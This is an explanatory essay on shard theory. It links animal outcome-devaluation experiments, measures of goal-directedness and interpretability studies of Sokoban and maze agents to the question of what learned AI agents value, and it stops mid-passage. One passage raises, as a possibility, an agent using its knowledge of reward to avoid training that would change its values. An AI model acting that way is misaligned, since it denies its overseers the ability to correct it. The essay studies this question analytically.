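| Full subagent | A part of her mind has its own picture of the house and works out its own ways of getting juice | A separate world model and a separate workspace for planning |

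The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A habit and a trained reflex differ mostly in scale, since neither depends on an expectation of what the movement will achieve. A heuristic and a shard that plans differ more. Both use the world model, but the heuristic uses only the child's belief about where the juice is, while planning also uses her predictions of what her movements would do.

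How sophisticated a behavior is and how many contexts activate it are separate questions. The CoinRun agent's crude tendency to head right may be active on every screen, while an elaborate plan for getting juice may be active only when a person is hungry in one particular kitchen.

A policy differs from all of these because it covers every situation, and an agent has only one policy at a time. A shard is one of the computations that produce the policy's probabilities, and it may contribute nothing in most situations. Two agents with identical policies could compute them differently, and so contain different shards.

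### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation is a standard test for distinguishing a habit from a goal-directed action. An experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, makes the food unattractive, and then checks whether the animal still presses. The animal should press less if it was pressing because it expected the food, but as much as before if the sight of the lever triggers the pressing.

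Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the classic version with hungry rats. The rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. In a final test where the lever delivered nothing, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls did. This held whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in alternation within each session.

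In the experiment, the rats earned sucrose pellets, and injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, caused the aversion (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats couldn't find out then that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food. The control group rules out the possibility that any food aversion makes rats press less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

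An experimenter can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavor of a liquid food. Before each test, the researchers fed them either that flavor or a different one for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for.

Further training can turn the same action into a habit. In 1982, Adams reported that rats' pressing became less sensitive to devaluation as training went on. But a conspicuous cue may do more to create a habit than many repetitions without one. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation as a group after at least 100 sessions, though individuals varied. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome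 Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, and the rats were sensitive after one session of this training but insensitive by the sixth.

A single animal can also show both patterns at once. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* describes rats that kept pressing the lever after the researchers devalued the food, but visited the food tray less often. "Habitual" and "goal-directed" therefore describe particular actions better than they describe whole animals, which fits a theory that divides an animal's motivation into parts.

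### Testing a juice reflex and a juice value shard

Suppose that drinking apple juice from a cup makes the baby ill. The next day, she sees a familiar, sealed pouch of juice. Her juice reflex responds to the look and position of the pouch, which have not changed, so she reaches for it as readily as before. The reflex might weaken, but only after she drinks the juice.

The prediction for a juice value shard is less obvious. The shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and the pouch still contains juice. The illness will make her reach less only if it affects the choice in some further way:

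- Credit assignment may have weakened the juice-shard when she fell ill.
- Her new distaste may be part of the shard's context, so that the shard is now less active.
- Another shard, which steers away from nausea, may bid against plans that the world model now predicts will end in nausea.

Suppose the baby can either reach or keep still, the logits for these are 2 and 0, and bids add to the logits. She reaches with a probability of 0.88. If a shard against nausea adds −3 to reaching, the probability falls to 0.27, even though the juice-shard is just as strong. The same shard could also hold back a juice reflex if it acted on the arm movement in time. The test therefore shows whether the baby's choice depends on how she now values the outcome, but not which of her shards is responsible. People and animals also sometimes crave things they no longer like, which further complicates the test.

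It would be more informative to change what is in the pouch. If the baby watches someone replace the juice with water, a shard that steers toward juice has no reason to favor reaching, whereas the reflex still responds to the pouch. Assuming that no other shard interferes, the two changes together would separate three of the computations in the first table:

| Computation | Juice now makes her ill | Pouch now contains water |
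|---|---|---|
| Reflex triggered by the sight of a pouch | Still reaches | Still reaches |
| Heuristic triggered by the belief that juice is behind her | Still turns around | Does not turn around |
| Juice value shard that plans | Reaches less only if the illness weakened or deactivated the shard | Does not reach |

The heuristic would look like a habit in the standard test even though it uses the world model, so insensitivity to devaluation is poor evidence that an action involves no world model.

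Continued pressing is not always evidence of a habit either. Balleine and Dickinson had found that rats often kept pressing after an illness until they tasted the sucrose again and discovered that they now disliked it. But Robert Rescorla found that rats could adjust without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues thought that the need for a second taste might depend on how close an action comes to the reward, so they trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar water. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately after a session with the sugar water, and half received it six hours later, a delay that earlier experiments had shown to be too long to devalue the sugar.

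The next day, with no reward available, the immediately injected rats performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and some then tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action without affecting the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action close to the reward depends on a learned anticipation of it, while an earlier action depends on the animal's direct experience of what the reward is now worth.

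If babies resemble rats in this respect, an aversion to juice could make the baby less likely to grab a pouch in front of her, but she might still turn around to look for one. Both tendencies are subshards of her juice-shard, so there might be no single answer to whether the juice-shard is a habit.

### The dispute over subagents

Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents with their own world models and mental workspaces. They estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is. A thermostat keeps a room near a certain temperature, but it has no map of the house and does not compare plans.

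Even a system this simple can bid for control of behavior. A commenter on one of Turner's essays compared shards to regions in the brain of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, as described in Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*. These regions specialize in behaviors such as tracking prey, clinging to a rock and fleeing. Each sends a bid to a structure called the striatum, and the bid is stronger when the situation suits that region's behavior. The striatum lets the strongest bid through and keeps the other behaviors switched off. The region for fleeing has to respond to predators but does not have to weigh fleeing against anything else.

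Chan contrasts shards with the subagents of other theories, in which an agent consists of several smaller agents that each maximize a utility function. Shards need not be rational, and some may be active in only a few situations. Shards are learned, whereas subagents can have desires that evolution hardwired. Chan adds that shards do no planning or search of their own by default. They carry out strategies learned through reinforcement and try to influence a shared planner.

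Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of essays about the mind as a collection of subagents, replied that his subagents were much more like shards than this contrast implied. They too can be inactive most of the time, and they send competing bids to a mechanism that selects among them based partly on reinforcement learning. Sotala had also distinguished goal-directed subagents from "habitual" ones, which mostly carry out reinforced strategies. In one of his examples, a person's anger has often caused harm, so their mind learns a rule that blocks anger by producing confusion. This rule can be mistaken for a "confusion" subagent that wants to suppress anger.

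Chan agreed that the two accounts have a lot in common, but he found "habitual subagents" an odd phrase because "agent" implies pursuing goals. Sotala said he had drifted toward "subsystems" and "parts" for the same reason, so their disagreement was largely about vocabulary. The remaining difference is that Chan required shards to be learned, while Sotala did not require this of subagents in his reply.

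A mathematical definition of a subagent would not settle whether shards are subagents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that an agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents. The proof combines subagents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each subagent's probability for an outcome to the power of that subagent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. For actions, this amounts to a weighted average of the subagents' logits. An agent with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "left", "right" and "jump" could consist of two equally weighted subagents with logits of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), or of two with logits of (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Nothing inside the network has to correspond to either pair, so such a split is no evidence that the network contains parts that behave like agents.

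### Shards that plan around other shards

Chan also lists among shard theory's claims that some shards are "agentic", meaning that they pursue a specific goal strategically in all contexts. In one of his examples, a "do work" shard steers a person away from distractions such as video games. If the person never sees the games, the shard for playing them does not become active.

This is compatible with Pope and Turner's estimate, which is only about most shards. An agentic shard need not be a full subagent. It could share a world model and planner with its rivals, as long as the world model includes predictions about the agent's own behavior, such as "if I turn on the console, I will play until midnight". A commenter asked Pope and Turner whether they denied that shards are full subagents only because shards share a world model. If so, their denial rules out very little agency in shards.

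Chan's own statements are harder to reconcile. He says that shards merely execute learned strategies by default, but also that some behave strategically. The phrase "by default" allows for both, but it doesn't explain how a shard comes to behave strategically. Calling a shard "contextually activated" is also strange if it is active in all contexts, because the description then excludes nothing.

The statements may be compatible, because a shard can get around a rival without planning. Suppose a student happens to leave his laptop at the office, studies from a book instead, and does well on a test. Credit assignment could then strengthen the habit of leaving the laptop behind, which would look strategic even if no part of him predicted that it would keep him from playing games.

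A new temptation would help tell the difference. If a friend offered to lend the student a console for the first time, a shard that had learned only the laptop trick would not affect the student's choice, while a shard that used predictions could bid against accepting. Even then, it would be unclear how much of the planning the shard did and how much was done by the planner it shares with the other shards.

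### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to replace the yes-or-no question about agency with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is justified to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that the system pursues a particular goal. For a single decision, it is

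$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where D is the decision, S is the situation and n is the number of options. The predicted policy, π with the subscript β, is a softmax whose logits are the expected utility of each option multiplied by β. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the formula uses whichever β predicts the system best.

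In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or right, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The proposed utility function is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69. This gives logits of 0.69 and −0.69, which predict the right probability, 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 prediction. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

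A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so would one that always avoided it, because β can be negative. A mouse that chose at random would score 0. The score is also always 0 for an outcome that the decision cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on agents in a small grid world. As they enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent's score for the true reward fell, because success became easier to achieve by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior, the agent's score for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares explained its behavior better than the reward did. The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the one that training rewarded.

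### Measuring part of a network

MEG can treat any variable in a causal model as the decision. In principle, the "agent" could be a single channel of a network, and its "environment" would be everything else, including the other channels. To compute MEG, a researcher would need to try out other policies, which activation patching could make possible, and sort the channel's possible values into a finite number of options. MacDermott and colleagues leave the inside of networks to future work, and suggest measuring how goal-directed a network is with respect to its own hidden states.

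Shards are hard to measure with MEG because they are active only in some contexts. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese in a tenth of contexts and chooses at random in the rest. It goes to the cheese 55% of the time overall, which gives a MEG of only 0.005. In the contexts where it always goes to the cheese, the MEG is 0.69. A utility function that values cheese only in those contexts would raise the overall MEG to 0.07. Researchers would therefore need a good idea of a shard's context before they could measure it.

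A more serious problem is that the measure cannot distinguish a motive from a detector. Suppose a channel is on when the cheese is to the left and off when it is to the right, and the network turns left whenever the channel is on. If we treat the channel's state as the decision and everything after it as the environment, each state is uniquely optimal for getting the cheese. The channel therefore scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. But it only supplies information about where the cheese is, and another network could use the same channel to run away from cheese. A high score therefore does not show that a component is a shard in the sense of something that steers behavior.

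Low scores are ambiguous too, since an agent may have a goal but pursue it incompetently. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by defining goal-directedness as the willingness to use a capability. It examines whether models fully use a capability when it is part of a larger task, and finds that most do not. This method works for whole models, but a single channel usually has no capabilities that a researcher could test separately.

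Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because goals can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, one of the ingredients, or relief from hunger. They make a similar objection to methods for finding goals inside a network, and conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

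The objection also applies to shards, since "juice-shard" could mean a shard for apple juice, sugar or colorful pouches. Experiments can distinguish some of these alternatives. Replacing the juice with water can show whether the shard is for juice or pouches, and devaluing only apple juice would help show whether it is for apple juice specifically or sweet drinks generally. Some alternatives will always remain untested, so any name for a shard's goal is provisional.

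### Agents that reason in text

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that writes out its reasoning, moved through a grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

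This is a rough counterpart to outcome devaluation, because the researchers removed the reason for getting the key and the model sometimes went for the key anyway. A learned tendency to collect keys, active when a key is in view, would explain the result. However, the prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have wrongly predicted that it would need the key. The historical definition of a shard would also require tracing the tendency to rewards in training, which the researchers did not do.

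Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's activations. Before the model reasoned, its activations contained a rough map of its own location and the goal's, along with information about several future moves. After it reasoned, they contained less of the map and more about the next move. So the inputs to later computations can change considerably within one decision. A sentence the model has just written could activate a shard, much as the thought of a friend can activate a friendship-shard. The text can also hold a plan that every later computation can use, so a model that plans in writing need not contain any shard that plans by itself.

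The person who opened the March 2026 forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* suggested that written reasoning offers a better, though imperfect, view of how models decide things. One commenter replied that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, and animals better than adult humans. This commenter agreed that today's models neither maximize anything nor aim at reward, but expected both behaviors to become likely as systems become more intelligent and reflective, so that the theory would be useful only until then. Another commenter suggested connecting the theory with research on the personas that language models adopt.

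The participants offered judgments but no experiments, and they did not examine any written reasoning in detail. The person who opened the discussion remained unsure whether the theory would still apply after one agentic shard had taken control. The 2022 definition could still apply, because it does not require an agent to have several shards, but calling the remaining computation a shard would say little more than that the agent has a goal.

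## How a shard comes to be about something in the world

The name "juice-shard" implies that the shard is about juice, and not about the sweet taste or the reward that juice brings. Pope and Turner derive this from the way credit assignment works. Applied to the baby who learned to drink from a pouch, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. The computations that led the baby to drink used the concept of juice.
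3. None of them used the concept of reward.
4. The strengthened computations therefore favor juice, not reward.

Chan takes shard theory to claim this about most shards. The theory allows that some shards may seek or avoid particular sensations instead.

### Credit for active concepts

A small calculation shows why it matters which concepts the baby was using. Suppose that she can either reach or keep still, and that the logit for keeping still is always 0. The logit for reaching is a weighted sum of the activations of four concepts:

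$$z = w_{\text{juice}}x_{\text{juice}} + w_{\text{pouch}}x_{\text{pouch}} + w_{\text{sweet}}x_{\text{sweet}} + w_{\text{reward}}x_{\text{reward}}$$

All the weights start at 0, so she reaches with a probability of 0.5. When she sees the pouch, her concepts of juice and of a pouch have an activation of 1, sweetness has 0.5, and reward has 0. She reaches and receives a reward R of 1. With a step size of 1, the policy-gradient method changes each weight by

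$$\Delta w_i = R\,\bigl(1-\pi(\text{reach})\bigr)\,x_i$$

The weights for juice and pouch rise to 0.5 and the weight for sweetness rises to 0.25, while the weight for reward stays at 0. In the same situation, she now reaches with probability 0.75. If she had also been thinking about reward, with an activation of 1, reward would have gained as much influence as juice did.

Nobody knows whether the brain's rule resembles this one, but the result would be similar under any rule that strengthens whatever was active and contributed to the choice.

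The calculation also assumes that the baby already has a concept of juice and that this concept affects her choice. Her earliest reflex depended only on how a pouch looks, so she did not yet have a concept of juice for a reward to strengthen.

The baby plausibly has no concept of reward, since babies know nothing about their own reward circuitry. But she knows what sweetness tastes like, and she may expect that taste as she reaches. The argument therefore explains why a shard would not be about reward better than it explains why a shard would not be about a sensation.

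The argument also has a gap, because it works for shards that plan but not for every computation that uses a concept. A rule such as "if there is juice behind me, turn around" uses the concept of juice as a trigger, not as a goal. For the baby to steer toward juice, she has to apply the concept to the predicted result of an action. If she turns around because she predicts that turning will bring juice into view, a reward can strengthen the link between predicting juice and adopting the plan.

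### Which concept gets the credit?

In the calculation, several concepts were active together when the reward came, so the reward did not strengthen just one. "Juice" and "pouch" gained the same weight. After that single reward, the baby would reach for an empty pouch with probability 0.62 and for a cup of juice with probability 0.65.

More varied experience helps separate the weights for juice and pouch. If she reaches for the cup and receives another reward, the weight for juice rises to 0.85 and the weight for pouch stays at 0.5. If she reaches for an empty pouch and gets nothing, the simplest algorithm changes no weights, because it multiplies the whole update by the reward, which is 0. A critic would fix this by comparing the reward with its prediction. If it had predicted 0.5, the shortfall would lower the weight for pouch from 0.5 to 0.31.

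A learned response can spread to things that were not part of the training. In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner reported that they had struck a steel bar behind an 11-month-old boy each time he touched a white rat. He came to fear the rat, but a rabbit, a dog, a sealskin coat and a Santa Claus mask with a cotton beard also distressed him, so his fear was not just about rats. The case is only an analogy, because the noise was not a reward for an action, but we can also ask what the baby's learned response to her pouch is about.

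CHAI describes credit assignment as both strengthening and generalizing the thoughts that led to a reward, but doesn't specify which features of a thought carry over to new situations. Varied experience cannot fully determine which features do. Turner points out that an agent trained on human approval would get the same feedback whether it pursued approval or only "approval until next year". He uses this to argue against the claim that training makes agents want approval, but the same argument applies equally to the claim that training makes a baby want juice. Predicting which concept a shard will favor also requires knowing which concepts the learner has, how active they are when it decides, and how it generalizes.

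### Would broad training favor reward itself?

Chan doubts that an agent trained on a broad range of tasks would keep pursuing features of the world that only happen to coincide with reward. As the agent trains on more kinds of tasks, fewer features match the reward every time. An agent that pursues an imperfect match will sometimes miss reward, so Chan expects training to favor agents that pursue a representation of the reward itself.

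CoinRun supports the first half of this, since agents learned "go right" less often when the coin's position varied in training. But the resulting agents go after coins, which are not themselves reward. Broad training can't separate what the rule rewards from the reward itself unless the agent can get one without the other, for example by tampering with its score. Chan's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that shards form around arbitrary stand-ins than against the idea that they are about things in the world.

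More generally, Turner thinks it is a mistake to predict an agent's goals from what training would favor without explaining how training would produce them. Wolves with sniper rifles would have a great advantage over other wolves, but no available series of mutations leads to them. Similarly, training updates depend on what the agent has actually done. Suppose an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft could earn a million points through a glitch by performing 300 precise actions. It would almost certainly never perform them by chance, so no update would strengthen them.

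A commenter replied that trained agents still tend to collect plenty of reward in situations that resemble their training. Turner agreed, but he considered this weak evidence about what they pursue. He thought it 2–5% likely that agents would base their decisions mainly on something tightly correlated with reward, but about 60% likely that they would care at least somewhat about reward for its own sake, as he thinks people do. These estimates are compatible with shard theory, because a shard for reward could exist alongside others.

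Such a shard is easier to imagine in an agent that understands its own training, like a language model that has read about reward. If the model thinks about reward while deciding what to do, and the decision is rewarded, credit assignment can strengthen that thought's influence, which would make the third premise false.

Knowing about reward does not guarantee this, though. The concept also has to affect the agent's choices, and it can lead the agent away from reward. Byrnes has avoided cocaine all his life because he knows he would become addicted and does not want to. An agent that already valued other things might similarly use its knowledge of reward to avoid situations that would change its values. Byrnes offers this only as a possibility, and Chan still thought reward-seeking was quite likely by default.

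### When is a representation about something?

To test claims like these in a network, researchers need a meaning of "about juice" that they can check. Two conditions are reasonable:

- **Tracking:** some pattern of activations varies with the presence or position of juice, including in situations where the usual signs of juice are missing.
- **Use:** if an experimenter changes this pattern and leaves the input alone, the network's decision changes as it would if the juice itself had changed.

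Tracking is not enough by itself, because a network can carry information that it never uses. A change in behavior is not enough either, because almost any large disturbance will change what a network does. The behavior has to change in the right way, and this should happen more often than it does with a random disturbance of the same size.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, use a similar standard, which requires a world model to preserve the structure of the environment and have a causal effect on the network's output. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the shortest path through mazes written as text. Each text lists the open connections between neighboring squares, separated by semicolons, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path. The researchers examined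 two of the networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of the mazes.

In both networks, components of the first layer copied the two squares of each connection to the position of the semicolon after it. To isolate the resulting representations, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a few features from a large set. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan combined a feature specific to the connection with one that it used for all connections.

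Spies and colleagues then switched on the feature for a connection that was missing from the maze and checked whether the network planned its path as if the connection were there. This worked in 35% of cases in Stan. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. All the removals failed in Stan, but this is weak evidence about its features, because the test mazes contained more connections than Stan could handle as text. Stan could sometimes handle additional connections when the researchers activated the features directly.

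These features meet both conditions, at least some of the time. But nobody rewarded Stan or Terry for reaching a target, and a map of open connections would be just as useful for avoiding one. So a network can have representations that are about its world and affect its output without containing any shards, unless prediction counts as reinforcement.

### Plans in a network trained on reward

Babies may get their concepts from prediction, but many artificial agents learn mainly from rewards. In model-free reinforcement learning, the designers give the agent neither a model of its environment nor a procedure for planning. Two studies used the puzzle game Sokoban to examine whether such an agent can develop a model anyway. The player has to push boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

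In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the activations at each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the raw board, so they were not just computing the answer from the board.

The researchers then built 200 levels in which the last box could take a short or a long route to its target. The agent normally chose the short one. They tried to change its plan by adding the probes' learned pattern for "no box will leave this square" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. When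 they tried to change the agent's own route instead of the box's, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%. The representations also emerged at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before its first move.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how a similar agent constructs its plans. They inspected all 96 channels of its recurrent layers, which carry activations from one step to the next, and classified 59 as path channels. Each represents future movement, in most cases in a single direction. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high value at a square means a box there will go right.

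To test the classification, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, which reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers wrote different moves into the box channels, the agent made the intended move 86.3% of the time.

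The agent extends its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activation from the old activations around it. A kernel for pushing right passes activation from one square to the next square on the right, which is where a pushed box would end up. Part of the game's rules is thus built into the weights. Other kernels work backward from the targets, so a plan can grow from both ends until the pieces meet:

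1. The network activates path channels near boxes and targets.
2. The kernels extend these short segments square by square.
3. If a segment hits a wall, the wall produces negative values, which the kernels carry back along the path. This weakens the failed plan and allows an alternative to grow.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the negative values positive. This kept the failed plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, perhaps because negative values have other functions there. The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting points, and these developed similar channels and kernels.

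The argument from credit assignment describes a learner that already has a concept when the reward arrives. In Sokoban, training on reward built the agent's representations and their influence on its actions together, so the agent had no finished concept beforehand for reward to reinforce. A shard and its concept can therefore develop at the same time, though this does not refute the argument.

The study also bears on whether such an agent decides by thinking about reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network's critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the agent estimates its reward from its plan rather than choosing the plan because of the estimate.

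The agent also favors something slightly different from what training rewarded. It lost 0.1 points per step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the path channels do not represent a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short plan meet sooner. The researchers showed this with a level that had a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they wrote both plans into the network with two squares missing from each, the agent took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the long plan and two from the short one, it took the short route.

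Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent has a learned value function that differs from its training reward. This reasonably describes how the agent chooses between paths, but it does not identify a shard. A path channel both predicts where a box will go and helps send it there, so it is hard to classify as a belief or a desire. The same problem arises with channels that track cheese in a maze. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the network's channels or explain what determines when the agent switches between boxes.

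It is also unclear what the agent's plans are ultimately about. They end at targets because the network starts its backward search there, but red squares marked the targets throughout training. An agent that aimed to put boxes on targets would have earned the same rewards as one that aimed to put them on red squares.

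## Shards and utility functions

An agent with a juice-shard and an agent whose utility function assigns juice a high value would both reach for a juice pouch. But Pope and Turner distinguish shards from utility functions, which grade options and stay the same across contexts. Shards instead bid for and against options, and their influence varies with context.

### What a utility function requires

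A utility function can describe an agent's choices only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence**, which applies to risky options: if the agent prefers an apple to a biscuit, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a pear to a coin flip between a biscuit and a pear.

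In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, plus a technical one about continuity, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the option the agent prefers. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores or calculates utilities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since people may have no view about some pairs of options. Most decision theorists require only that people could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules, especially transitivity. Having shards for only some things would not make an agent irrational by this standard.

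Bidding and grading are different ways of reaching a decision. An agent that grades plans gives each one a number and picks the plan with the highest. A shard can push for one plan without evaluating the others, and it can affect which plans the agent thinks of. But if bids add up, their totals rank the available plans just as grades would. Someone who saw the agent choose in only one context could not tell whether it used bids or grades, so the claim about context matters more for behavior.

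### A cycle of snacks

Suppose a colleague offers a woman two snacks at a time from a set of three: an apple, a plain biscuit and a chocolate bar. She notices a different contrast in each pair, which activates a different shard.

| Pair offered | What stands out | Active shard | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or biscuit | One is a fruit | Health | Apple |
| Biscuit or chocolate | One is cheaper | Thrift | Biscuit |
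| Chocolate or apple | One is sweeter | Sweetness | Chocolate |

No ranking of the three snacks fits these choices. The apple would need a higher utility than the biscuit, the biscuit a higher utility than the chocolate, and the chocolate a higher utility than the apple. The apple's utility would then be greater than itself.

The cycle appears because the pair on offer changes which shard is active, not merely because there are several shards. If all three were active for every pair, and each always made the same bid for a given snack, every snack would have a fixed total bid, and these totals would rank the snacks without a cycle.

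The woman has no utility function if the outcomes are just snacks, but she has one if each outcome also includes the menu the snack was chosen from. One such function assigns 1 to an apple chosen over a biscuit, a biscuit chosen over chocolate, and chocolate chosen over an apple, and 0 to the other three combinations. Her preferences over these outcomes are transitive, because an apple chosen over a biscuit and an apple chosen over chocolate count as different outcomes.

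A similar method works for any behavior. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object, even a rock, perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior and 0 to all others. The comment nevertheless says that coherent preferences have an important connection with goal-directed behavior, which the rock example does not rule out.

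Philosophers use the same move to defend transitivity against apparent counterexamples. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses John Broome's warning that describing outcomes ever more finely can make transitivity an empty requirement. If any difference in context can create a new outcome, no set of choices can violate it.

A reasonable restriction is to include the menu only when the agent cares about it. A polite guest might take an apple from a bowl of two but leave the last one for someone else. For him, taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. The woman may not care what she turned down. If so, she would pay a cent to exchange a biscuit for an apple, another to exchange the apple for chocolate, and a third to exchange the chocolate for a biscuit. She would then have the snack she started with and three cents less.

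### What difference remains

The claim that shards are not utility functions therefore cannot mean that no utility function fits the choices shards produce. Explanations in terms of shards and utility functions can still differ in what they predict, how much they rule out and what they imply about the agent's mechanism.

The six numbers for snacks and menus do not predict what the woman would do if her colleague offered her a pear. Someone would have to watch her choose and then add more numbers. The shard explanation does predict that if the colleague hid the prices, the woman might stop choosing the biscuit over the chocolate but should still choose the apple over the biscuit. A defender of utility functions could make the same prediction by giving health, price and sweetness weights that depend on what she notices, but for her behavior that would be the shard explanation in different notation.

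Letting a utility function depend on context also makes it much less restrictive. Ignoring ties, there are eight possible patterns of choice among three snacks offered in pairs, and six of them fit a ranking. With ten snacks, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, and an ordinary utility function rules out all but the 3.6 million that fit a ranking. A utility function that can vary freely with the menu can fit any of the patterns.

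*AI agents have contextual utility functions* (2026), an essay presented as a variation on shard theory, uses a similar count to argue that context-dependent preferences are more likely. It replaces the usual function U(s), where s is a state of the world, with U(s, c), where c is the context. There are vastly more functions of the second kind, so the essay concludes that an AI agent that starts with a random policy will probably have one. This argument gives equal weight to every possible function, although a network's design and training make some far more likely than others. The count also weakens the thesis, because if almost any policy fits some function of the second kind, attributing one to an agent tells us very little about the agent.

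Shard theory claims that separate learned computations produce the woman's choices. If an experimenter could switch off her thrift shard, her choice between biscuit and chocolate might change while her other choices stayed the same. The fitted utility function doesn't imply this, because many different mechanisms could produce the choices it describes. The essay on contextual utility functions describes a policy as turning an observation into a utility function and then using that function to pick an action, but it acknowledges that the agent's actual algorithm may not work this way.

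### Avoiding the sweets aisle

Pope and Turner apply their account to several human inconsistencies, such as a shopper staying out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. They argue that this would make no sense if she maximized a utility function over things like sweets, health and leisure, because she would decide whether to buy sweets and walking past them would do no harm. Shard theory can explain her detour by the fact that her shard for sweets is less active when she cannot see them. The same explanation applies to Chan's example of the person who avoids video games.

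Economists have a way to explain her detour with a fixed utility function. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. In their model, the value of a menu A is

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

Here u is how much she values an option when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest u + v. If she resists the most tempting option, she loses utility equal to the difference between its v and the v of the option she picks.

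Suppose going home without sweets has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and buying sweets has a u of 2 and a v of 2. If she avoids the aisle, going home without sweets is the only option on the menu, so the menu has a value of 5. In the aisle, she would still resist, because u and v add up to 5 for going home without sweets and 4 for buying them, but subtracting the temptation of 2 leaves a value of 3. She would therefore accept a detour around the aisle if it lowered the value by less than 2. If the sweets had a v of 4 instead, she would buy them, and the menu's value would be 2.

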